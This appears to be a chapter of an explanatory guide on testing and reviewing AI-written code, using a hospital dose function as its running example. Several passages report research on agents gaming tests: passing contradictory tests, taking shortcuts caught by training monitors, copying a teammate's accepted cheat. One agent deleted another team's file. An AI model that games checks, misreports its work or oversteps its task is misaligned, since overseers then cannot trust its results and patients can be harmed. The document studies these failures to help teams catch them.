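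The dose function could fail the same way the database did once it has a unit field. Suppose the code compares the number in the weight field with 66.7 before it converts pounds to kilograms. Tests of the unit and the cap both pass, because 44 lb gives 290 mg and 80 kg gives 1,000 mg. But a child who weighs 100 lb, about 45 kg, gets 1,000 mg instead of 680 mg. A test that combines pounds with a number above 66.7 would find the fault.

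Showing the agent more tests of this kind helps only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on one database task shrank from 35 to 9 points, but the gap on the compiler grew by 25 points. Sion and April found no gap in their small, precisely specified services, so the dose function is probably at less risk of one.

SpecBench can't easily separate an agent that cuts corners from one that isn't good enough. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing tests so that they contradict the task's description. The instructions gave priority to the description, so any program that passed the tests had violated it. When the tests for each task contained one wrong expected value, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench but 2.9 percent of those based on contest problems.

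The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92 percent under a loose instruction and 1 percent when it was told to stop and explain any faulty test. OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. Strict wording had less effect on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66 to 54 percent. Letting GPT-5 hand the task to a person lowered its rate to 9 percent, but the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero for every model but also somewhat reduced honest successes. Making the tests read-only was a compromise between hiding them and giving full access. These models are a year or more old, but the precautions take almost no effort.

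Training can strengthen a model's habit of passing tests through shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* compares two versions of a Qwen model, one of which lost reward during training whenever a monitor found a suspicious shortcut in the record of its work. On average over three benchmarks, the version trained without the monitor passed through such shortcuts in 28.57 percent of attempts and passed cleanly in 40.22 percent. For the version trained with the monitor, the figures were 0.56 and 60.53 percent. The total pass rates were 68.8 percent without the monitor and 61.1 percent with it, so anyone who looked only at the test results would have picked the worse model. However, the same monitor was used to measure the shortcuts, so any it didn't recognise would count as clean passes.

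Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and says that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places. The scenarios cover more than tests. In one, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using. The rates are therefore a reason to prefer one model to another, but they don't predict how many of a model's programs will be faulty.

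A low cheating rate in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions promised that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. A team that catches a cheat should probably delete it from files and messages that other agents can read, and restart the work in a clean session.

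### Tests that an agent writes for itself

Many teams start without tests and let the agent write them. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied this with four models from 2024 in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. Each model wrote a program and ten tests for a small Python problem, ran the tests, and revised the program if any failed. The models chose sensible inputs but often got the expected outputs wrong. GPT-4o got about 90 percent of the outputs right on one benchmark, but only 59 percent of its test suites were free of errors.

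One wrong expected output in a test is enough to send a correct program back for repair. On easy contest problems, 89.3 percent of GPT-4o's first programs were correct, but nearly two thirds of those correct programs failed at least one of the tests it wrote. After two rounds of repair guided by its own tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on a standard set of problems fell from 89.0 to 79.3 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also gave it correct tests, and the rate rose to 94.5 percent, so the model could repair programs well enough when the tests were right.

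Newer models still tend to write checks that reject too much. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote programs to judge whether an agent had completed a task. These checkers rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, wrote checkers that rejected 94.6 percent of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4 percent of valid ones. In the analysed records, at least 88 percent of the wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. The models had tried these checkers only on solutions that shared the checkers' mistaken assumptions, or had never confirmed that a correct solution could pass.

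The tasks in VerifierBench allow many different solutions, which makes them harder to judge than a dose, but the remedy is the same. The tester runs the tests on a program known to be right and, if possible, on another correct program that works differently. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) gives credit only for checks that reject a faulty program and accept every correct one in its collection.

### A fresh tester against the builder's own tests

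Sion and April ran the most direct experiment on whether someone else should write the tests. They preregistered the hypotheses that a tester starting fresh would catch more faults than the builder's own tests, and that a tester from another company would make a difference. The experiment used three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. The researchers wrote the first, and models that took no further part in the experiment wrote the other two. Each service had ten requirements, and the three services contained 46 planted faults. Every fault was a small edit that the visible tests missed and the hidden tests caught.

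The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, ran five times per service and wrote its own tests each time. The fresh tester was usually the same model in a new session, without the builder's conversation or tests. It wrote tests from the specification alone, from the specification and the code together, or from the specification first and then the code.

| Author of the tests | What the author worked from | Planted faults caught (%) | Tests that reject correct code (%) |
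|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, visible tests and its own code | 85.1 | 0.6 |
| Same model, fresh session | Specification only | 90.6 | 1.9 |
| Same model, fresh session | Specification and code together | 93.7 | 1.0 |
| Same model, fresh session | Specification first, then code | 95.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5, fresh session | Specification first, then code | 85.1 | 2.3 |

The fresh tester that scored 95.4 percent did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on 34. Chance would rarely produce such a split (p = 0.006). On the equipment service, the builder and the fresh Claude testers caught the same 14 of the 15 faults every time. On the payment service, two of the planted faults tied information to a single login session instead of to the user. The builder had coded this correctly every time but never tested it, so its tests caught those faults in none of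 ten chances, while the fresh tester's tests caught them in six.

Using another company's model did not help. GPT-5.5 did worse than the fresh Claude session on 13 faults and better on none. The comparison covered only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been the weaker tester. Its errors may also overlap with Claude's, as errors in separately written programs often do. The result supports starting a new session, but it is weak evidence against using other models.

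The experiment can't show that independent testing keeps faulty software out of use, because all 15 finished programs were correct. The extra tests would be useful later, when somebody changes the payment code and accidentally ties a payment to one login. The experiment also doesn't show that the fresh start made the difference. The best tester used about 126,000 more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per service, and it received faulty copies of the program that its tests had missed. A builder given the same extra tokens and faulty copies might have closed some of the gap.

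The researchers' test harness, the software that runs the tests, was also faulty. It called every test without inputs, so any test that needed an input failed on every program, including the correct reference version. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had first looked wrong. Sion and April had excluded all of these when counting caught faults, so the error put the fresh testers at a disadvantage. With the harness repaired, the best tester caught 221 of 230 faults (46 faults in five runs each), and the builder's tests caught 196.

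The effect on release decisions was worse. If any failed test blocked a release, the best tester's results would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs, and eight even after the repair. A few wrong tests in a large suite can cause this. In one run, the builder traced the failures to the harness and left its code unchanged. The builder must therefore be free to dispute a test, and someone needs to review each disputed test.

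### Properties and planted faults on the dose function

A property-based test checks a rule that every output must obey, on inputs that a tool generates. The tester doesn't need a separate expected value for each weight. For weights in steps of 0.1 kg, the ward's record implies four rules about the dose:

- It is never above 1,000 mg.
- It is always a multiple of 10 mg.
- Up to 66.6 kg, it is at most 15 mg per kg and less than 10 mg below that.
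- It never falls as the weight rises.

A version without the cap passes any number of tests below 66.7 kg. Because of rounding, its first wrong result is 1,010 mg, at 67.4 kg. If the tool picks weights evenly between 2 and 100 kg, about a third will be high enough to expose the fault, and 20 tests will almost certainly find it. If it copies the weights of the ward's patients, and 2 percent of them are that heavy, even 100 tests will miss the fault 13 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). To find faults, the tester should choose extreme and unusual inputs far more often than they occur in real life.

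The four rules are still incomplete. A program with a cap of 990 mg satisfies all of them, so the tests must keep the worked case of 1,000 mg at 80 kg. A tester could cover every case by writing the full formula as one property, but that would duplicate the program, and an agent that had misread the record would probably misread it again. Short rules, by contrast, are something the pharmacist can check at a glance.

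Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A tool makes copies of the program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the tests on all of them. If at least one test fails on a faulty copy, the tests have caught that fault. Some changes make no difference to any output, so the score leaves them out:

mutation score = faults caught / (faults planted − faults with no effect).

Here are five changes to the dose function and what the original tests at 10, 20 and 40 kg make of them.

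| Planted change | Original tests | Test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies by 14 instead of 15 | Catch it | 10 kg must give 150 mg, and this copy gives 140 mg |
| Has no cap | Miss it | 80 kg must give 1,000 mg, and this copy gives 1,200 mg |
| Rounds to the nearest 10 mg instead of down | Miss it | 13.7 kg must give 200 mg, and this copy gives 210 mg |
| Counts a blank weight as zero | Miss it | A blank field must give a message and no dose |
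| Applies the cap from 1,000 mg instead of above 1,000 mg | Miss it | None, because the output never changes |

The original tests score 25 percent (1 out of 4), and adding the three missing tests raises the score to 100 percent. A coverage report, which counts the lines of code that ran during testing, could have shown 100 percent from the start. If a single line takes the smaller of 15 times the weight and 1,000, a test for a 10 kg child runs that line without reaching the cap of 1,000.

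A high mutation score doesn't prove that tests are good either, because mutation tools mostly plant simple faults. In Sion and April's study, the builder's tests had a median mutation score of 95.2 percent but caught only 85.1 percent of the 46 faults designed by the researchers and two other models. The list of missed faults is more useful than the score because it shows which tests to add. For example, if a copy of the code without the cap still passes, a test for the cap is missing.

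### What 300 passes allow

Testers can also use random inputs to estimate how often the program will fail in use. Suppose it fails on a share p of real cases, and the team draws n cases at random. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If code passes n randomly chosen tests with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 passes and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. On a ward that gives 200 doses a day, that would mean two wrong doses daily. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 passes with no failures. If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent.

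The calculation depends on several assumptions, and model-written code can easily break them:

- The cases are a random sample of real use. Three hundred round numbers that an agent made up don't qualify, and neither do last year's patients if the ward has since started to admit older teenagers.
- The cases are independent. Thirty weighings of the same ten children provide less evidence than 300 children.
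- The expected outputs are right. If the pharmacist and the program both misread the cap, all 300 cases pass.
- Neither the agent nor the team used these cases to write or repair the code. After a repair, the count starts again with a new sample.

The bound also counts all failures equally, whether a dose is 10 mg too low or double what it should be. A fault that affects one child in 500 will usually not appear among 300 cases. The team therefore needs to test the extreme weights as well as the random sample.

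### An order of work

Whoever writes the tests should work from the ward's record before seeing any code. In Sion and April's best condition, tests written from the specification alone caught 213 of the 220 faults found. Tests written after reading the code caught 186 of the same faults and added seven. Working from the specification also exposes gaps in it. The fresh testers raised at least one open question in 91 percent of runs, and on the ward such questions go to the pharmacist before anyone writes the function.

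For the dose function, a fresh session or a colleague writes the worked cases, the four properties and a few tests that combine features, such as a large weight entered in pounds. The pharmacist checks the expected doses by hand. The tester then runs the suite on a correct version, such as a simple spreadsheet the pharmacist trusts, and on one with an obvious fault. If the correct version fails or the faulty one passes, the tester fixes the tests or the harness before running them on the model's code.

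The agent that writes the function gets some of these tests in read-only files, and the rest stay hidden from it. It is instructed to give the record priority over the tests and to stop and report any conflict between them.

Once the function passes, the tester reads the code for weak points. If the code handles a weight above 66.7 in a separate branch, the tester adds cases on both sides of that number, in both units. Mutation testing then shows which planted faults the tests still miss. When a test fails, the agent receives the input, the output and the rule in the record that the output breaks, but not the test, which makes it harder to fit the code to the test. If the agent disputes the failure, the pharmacist decides based on the record.

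The random sample of real weights is run last, because it is a valid check only if nobody has used it before. After that, the whole suite runs again whenever anyone changes the function. If the hospital raises the cap, the test at 80 kg should fail, and someone has to update the record before anyone changes the test.

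## Reviewing the code, by people and by models

Suppose the dose function has passed every test and the agent submits it as a pull request. To handle pounds, the agent also edited a conversion routine that the ward's fluid chart uses, and the chart now shows wrong volumes. The number 15 appears in four places, so whoever updates the rule next year may change only three. The function also accepts a weight that a nurse entered in the ward's record two years ago, because nobody thought to limit how old a weight could be. The dose function's tests would catch none of these problems. Code review might, because someone other than the author examines the whole change before it becomes part of the software.

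*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that 77 percent of the issues reviewers identify concern how easy the code is to understand and change, while the other 23 percent concern wrong behaviour.

### Changes that pass the tests and still get rejected

In a study published in March 2026, METR compared test results with maintainers' reviews. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects, reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests for three open-source Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether good changes fail the tests, and found that they rarely do. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave their main reason.

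Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR set a baseline by also giving the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the same projects had once merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34 percent became 50 percent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem.

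By comparison, the stronger SWE-ABS tests reject 18.6 percent of passing patches. Much of the difference probably comes from code that works but that a maintainer wouldn't want to look after.

Today's agents may do better, since the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainers' comments and revise. METR doesn't conclude that agents can't produce mergeable work. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents, but they may have recognised some of the human-written changes, which would have raised the baseline.

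A rejection for poor code matters more the longer the software will be in use. The script that converts the ward's weights runs once, so clumsy code does little harm if it converts the right records. Several people may have to change the dose function over the next ten years, and each will have to understand it first.

### What is known about human reviewers

There is no good measurement of how many faults people find when they review model-written code. The closest studies measure things like how long reviewers look at the code or how often they approve it.

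Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners while they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool and showed the prompt it had supposedly received. Each passage carried the label for only some participants. Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, by as much as 60 percent (15 seconds) on a 25-line passage. But their eyes moved in jumps of the same length, which suggests that they read no more closely, although many said they had.

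The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't score whether anyone found them, so it is unknown whether the extra seconds helped. Fourteen participants used the prompt in the label. Some treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, while others read it as an explanation of what the code did. Reading it as an explanation is riskier because the code may not do what the prompt asked.

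Tufano and colleagues measured how well developers found issues, although in programs that people had written. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, and 29 developers did 72 reviews. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and the rest from a list of every planted issue, which the developers believed a model had produced.

Developers kept 89 percent of the issues GPT-4 had raised and mostly looked at the lines it had flagged. They reported more minor issues than developers who started from scratch, but no more serious ones. GPT-4's review saved no time, and neither did the complete list, because developers still had to check each point in the code. GPT-4 is an old model, and a better one would point reviewers to more of the serious faults, but they may well still look mainly where it points.

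This tendency is related to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following bad advice from missing a problem that the tool didn't flag. In code review, the missed problem is harder to guard against, because a reviewer can check a wrong comment against the code, but nothing draws attention to a missing one.

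Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, 11,429 reviews in all. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

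But the agents improved during those months, and reviewers would reasonably approve better code more often and with fewer comments. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality, so they can't rule out this explanation. A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found the change in approvals, but it didn't find the decline in the language of comments expected from inattentive reviewers.

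Other data suggest that oversight has become stricter. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Both trends may be real, since people can review more changes while reviewing each one less thoroughly.

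Such counts also depend on who qualifies as a reviewer. For 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had started the agent. If that developer counts as independent, agents' code gets more independent review than people's code, and otherwise it gets less. For a dose function, it is safer to treat that developer as an author, because a developer who took "at most 1 g" to be a daily limit when writing the prompt will think a program with a daily limit is right.

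### Who bears the cost of review

Agents have made code much easier to write, but people still have to review it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, and 77.8 percent said they had more pull requests to review since agent-written ones became common. Over half called the increase moderate or significant. Some respondents were recruited from people known to have reviewed agents' work, so the share among all developers may be lower. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91 percent in teams that used AI heavily.

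*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more comments on agent-written code than on human-written code. In one conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it couldn't open one.

When a change arrives without a reason, evidence of testing or an owner, the reviewer has to supply what is missing. Rahman and colleagues call this work "reviewability debt". Few of their respondents would reject a change just because a model wrote it. Respondents want a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who will answer questions and maintain the code. Some projects have made such conditions formal. A survey that Rahman and colleagues cite found AI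 policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74 percent required human involvement.

On the ward, the analyst spends five minutes asking an agent for a new feature, and the pharmacist may then spend an afternoon working out what the resulting code does. The analyst can take on some of that work by running the worked cases and listing everything the change affects before the pharmacist sees the code.

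### How well models review code

A model can review a small change for a few cents. Shen and colleagues tested how many wrong changes such a reviewer would stop. They took 90 agent-written patches for Django that had passed the benchmark's original tests. After correcting some of the SWE-ABS labels, they counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, for 810 reviews in total. The reviewer had the problem report and the project's code, and could write and run tests, but did not have the tests behind the labels.

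| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | 12.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 | 7 | 0.4 |
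| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 0.8 |

Every model caught more wrong patches at higher effort, but even the best setting accepted 25 of the 55, or 45 percent. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of the 32 wrong patches whose failing test may check more than the problem report requires, but only one of the six whose failing test clearly matched the report. The true miss rate for serious faults could therefore be well below 45 percent, but six patches are too few to estimate it. Opus 5.5 also sorted the patches into these groups, and Shen and colleagues say a person should redo the sorting.

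Anyone who reads a model's comments as well as its verdict will learn more. Across all nine settings, the models rejected the patch in 205 of 495 reviews of wrong patches, but they named the fault in 257, including 111 reviews that accepted the patch. Rejecting every change that drew such a remark would also block some correct code. It is unclear how much, because Shen and colleagues didn't classify the remarks on correct patches that the models accepted.

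*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) introduced CRBugBench, a benchmark that scores code reviews by the known bugs their comments identify instead of by their verdicts. It has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that somebody later fixed. In half of them, a reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge, and in the other half it was discovered afterwards. The best review agent, based on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9 percent of cases, at about $3 per review. An agent based on Opus 4.6, a model five months older, did so in 47.7 percent.

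It is tempting to set that 71.9 percent against the 50 percent that human reviewers found, but the researchers chose the 50 percent when they drew half the bugs from each group. The 82.1 percent they give for people and the agent together follows from the same choice. People found all the bugs in the first half, and the agent found 64.2 percent of those in the second:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 64.2 = 82.1.

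The agent found nearly two thirds of the bugs that had got past the project's own process and missed about a fifth of those that a person had caught, so the agent and human reviewers each find bugs that the other misses. CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms, so it can't show how many useless comments a reader would have to get through.

The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5 percent on code from inside a large company. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects. Finding the rest took knowledge of the surrounding code or the business. The agents had more trouble recognizing a bug than finding the file that contained it. In the open-source tasks, they opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and only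 8 percent of their steps ran any code.

Some agents also relied on the author's descriptions of the code. In one task, a code comment and the pull request description both described behaviour that the code didn't have, and every model tested approved the faulty line. On the ward, a comment such as "cap applied after conversion to kilograms" could have the same effect if the code applies the cap before converting.

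A reviewer also can't detect a violation of a rule it has never seen. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers found between 0 and 100 percent of planted bugs, depending on how specific the relevant rule was to a field such as insurance or aircraft maintenance. A panel of four models from three families had the same range. Without the ward's record, no model can determine whether the hospital wants a cap per dose or per day, and the code looks equally tidy either way.

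Human reviewers ask for explanations more often than AI reviewers do. Zhong and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of AI reviewers' comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. Among people's comments, 31 percent of those on human-written code and 17 percent of those on agent-written code asked for an explanation. A person might ask, for example, why the code accepts a weight from two years ago, and the answer may be that nobody had considered it.

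Developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5 percent of those from people. The gap doesn't prove that the AI suggestions were wrong, because AI reviewers made more than three times as many and developers may feel freer to ignore a machine. Someone still has to sort through the suggestions. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reported fixing more than 100 problems that AI tools had found, but he warned, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), that the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

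### What a review gate achieves

A team can use a model reviewer as a gate, which blocks a change unless the reviewer accepts it. Three numbers determine how many of the accepted changes are wrong: the share w of incoming changes that are wrong, the share a of wrong changes that the reviewer accepts, and the share f of correct changes that it rejects. The share of accepted changes that are still wrong is

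wa / (wa + (1 − w)(1 − f)).

Shen and colleagues put w at 16.7 percent for passing Django patches, based on the SWE-ABS tests. In their best setting, a was 45 percent. Across all nine settings, the reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times out of 315, so f is about 9 percent. For 1,000 changes, these rates give the following result.

| | Wrong changes | Correct changes |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive at the gate | 167 | 833 |
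| Accepted | 75 | 762 |
| Rejected | 92 | 71 |

Of the 837 accepted changes, 75 are wrong. The gate has cut the share of wrong changes from one in six to one in eleven, which is a good return for a few cents per review but nowhere near enough for code that handles medicine doses. Of the 163 rejected changes, 71 are correct, so a team that trusted every rejection would waste a lot of time on unnecessary repairs.

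As agents improve, a larger share of the reviewer's rejections will be false alarms. If only 5 percent of incoming changes are wrong and the reviewer's error rates stay the same, about 2.5 percent of accepted changes are wrong, but three quarters of the rejections are false alarms. Developers who keep finding that rejections were mistaken will probably start to override them by habit, including the correct ones.

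Adding Haiku as a second reviewer would have added little, because Opus had already caught most of the wrong patches that Haiku caught. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to accept the same patch in about 13 cases (26 × 28 ÷ 55), but they did so in 21.

When Opus alone reviews the same stream of 1,000 changes, 9.1 percent of the changes it accepts are wrong. Requiring both models to accept would lower that to between 8.0 and 8.5 percent, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the figure would be about 5.5 percent. Shen and colleagues found that the particular patch explained 56 percent of the variation in what reviewers caught, while the choice of model and effort explained only 5 percent, so patches that are hard for one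 reviewer tend to be hard for the others.

These reviewers come from one company, but combining models from different companies may not help much. Yang and colleagues had an agent combine three independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised the share of known bugs found by 2 to 5 percentage points at more than three times the cost. Combining reviews from three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, did no better. Telling a single reviewer to report more of what it found raised the share by 5 to 6 points at about the same cost as the original review.

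Running the same reviewer again is an even weaker check. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict on all 20. A second check is more useful if it relies on different information. A pharmacist who works from the record may notice a wrong cap that two models have accepted, and a test at 100 lb will fail however convincing the code looks.

### Do people have to read the code?

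Developers disagree about how much code review people should still do. Agarwal and colleagues had models sort through 3,100 public articles and discussion threads about code review, then worked out by hand how the claims relate to one another. Their findings describe what practitioners believe and argue, and nobody has yet tested them as a theory.

Some practitioners hold that a person should read every change. They argue that polished code makes readers less careful and hides errors that only close attention reveals. They also value the understanding that comes from reading. If nobody has followed the logic of the dose function, the team can't quickly explain a strange result when a nurse calls about it. Teams that stop reading build up "comprehension debt", the gap between what the software does and what anyone on the team understands. Later reviews then get worse, because the reviewers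 know the code less well each time.

Others would have people inspect evidence about the code instead, such as the specification, the tests, the results on worked cases and a comparison of behaviour before and after the change. An agent can produce thousands of lines in an hour, and a person who has to approve all of them will skim. Skimming may be worse than not reading, because it leaves a record of approval without a real check. Evidence also opens the review to people who can't read code. The pharmacist, for example, can check that an 80 kg adolescent gets 1,000 mg. But evidence covers only what somebody thought to check, and it wouldn't reveal the four copies of the number 15.

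A third group would automate the review. Models are fast and cheap, they find many bugs that people miss, and they are improving quickly. But they also accept plausible mistakes, and different models make many of the same errors. Yang and colleagues conclude that a "lights off" factory, where AI writes and reviews the code without human supervision, is justified only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

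Speed is the best-supported argument for automation. A second study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), covered 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects. It found faster decisions where AI agents took part in reviews, at least in projects that had adopted AI reviewers gradually or had taken up AI agents rapidly. No combination of people and AI consistently beat people alone on both speed and quality. The study measured quality by warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or an author who always has the same reviewer, and did not count the faults that reviews missed. Agents also reviewed larger changes, so they may not have caused the extra warning signs.

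Measuring how many faults people find by reading code would resolve much of the disagreement. If careful readers catch most of what tests and models miss, reading is worth the time. If they catch almost nothing, the only reason left to read is to understand the code. Until then, the code's size and the consequences of a mistake are a reasonable guide to how much a person should read. The dose function is perhaps 20 lines long and a mistake can injure a child, so a person should read all of it. For a booking system of 10,000 lines, it makes more sense to read the parts that handle payments and personal data closely and to rely on evidence for the rest.

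### A review procedure

The first step is to keep each change small. In CRBugBench, agents were less likely to find the bug in large changes and in those that mixed several kinds of file, and human reviewers have the same trouble. The team should have the agent submit the unit field, the dose rule and the screen as separate pull requests. If the agent also tidies up the shared conversion routine, that should be a fourth pull request, reviewed by someone who knows the fluid chart.

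Each pull request should include a statement of intent. For the dose rule, the statement quotes the entry in the ward's record and lists any other parts of the software that the change touches and anything nobody has tested. A person has to confirm the statement, because an agent that misread the record will confidently describe its misreading. The model reviewer needs the record too. It helps if the reviewer first works out from the code alone what the change does, then compares that with the statement, so that a wrong description is less likely to mislead it.

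The depth of the review depends on what a mistake could do and how easily the team could undo it.

| Change | Who reviews it | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of a heading | A model, after the tests pass | The changed lines, with a person checking a sample each month |
| Layout of the dose screen | A model and a nurse | The code for the model, the working screen for the nurse |
| Rounding or cap in the dose rule | A programmer, the pharmacist and a model | Every line against the record, and the worked cases |
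| Script that converts stored weights | Two programmers and a model | Every line, the rehearsal on a copy and the restored backup |

People should read the change before they see the model's comments. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding before seeing a machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance on it. The programmer writes a short list of concerns, then opens the model's review and looks into every difference between the two, even if the model approved the change.

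One named person is responsible for the change after the merge. This can be the analyst who prompted the agent, as long as somebody else reviews it. Before approving, the reviewer asks the analyst to explain, without the agent's help, how the code handles a child who weighs 100 lb and where it does so. If the analyst can't answer, the change isn't ready, even if every test passes.

Yu and colleagues suggest countering habituation by rotating reviewers and taking a second look when one person has approved a long run of changes. A team can also measure its reviewers' detection rate, much as mutation testing does for a test suite. With the team's prior agreement, someone occasionally plants a realistic fault in a pull request and removes it before the merge. If reviewers find six of ten faults, the true rate could be from about 30 to 80 percent, so the team should keep counting for a year before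 relying on the figure.

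## Finding security weaknesses before release

The hospital now wants a web page where parents can look up their child's doses at home, and an agent writes it. When a parent logs in, the page opens at an address ending in /doses/1041, where 1041 is the child's record number. The tests confirm that the page shows the right child, doses and dates, and that no one can open it without logging in. Then a parent changes 1041 to 1042 and sees another child's name, weight and medicines.

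In a hospital's web program for viewing children's records, the features the hospital asked for all work. But the program checks only that the visitor has logged in, not that the record belongs to the visitor's child, so any logged-in visitor can open another child's record by changing the web address.

### Why working code can be insecure

Functional tests check that software does what it should, but security depends largely on what it must never do, whoever the visitor is and whatever they send. On the doses page, users should be able to open only the records they have permission to see. If 1,000 parents have one child each, there are 1,000 pairings of parent and record that the page should allow and 999,000 that it should block, and tests of the requested feature use only the allowed ones.

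Random testing can estimate an upper limit on how often software fails in normal use, but that doesn't show the software is secure, because an attacker looks for an input that causes a failure and then sends it as often as they like.

Some leaks don't show in a program's output. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) describes a password check that an agent wrote for Django. It returned the right results, but it responded faster for some accounts than for usernames that didn't exist. An attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames were real.

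### How often agents leave a weakness in working code

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measures function and security separately, using 150 weaknesses in real software. The researchers removed the code around each weakness and had agents rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. For each weakness, there were three tasks, which were to write a function, a whole file and a large part of the project. Hidden functional tests checked the result, and security tests attacked the running program. The researchers accepted a pair of test suites only if the original code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both.

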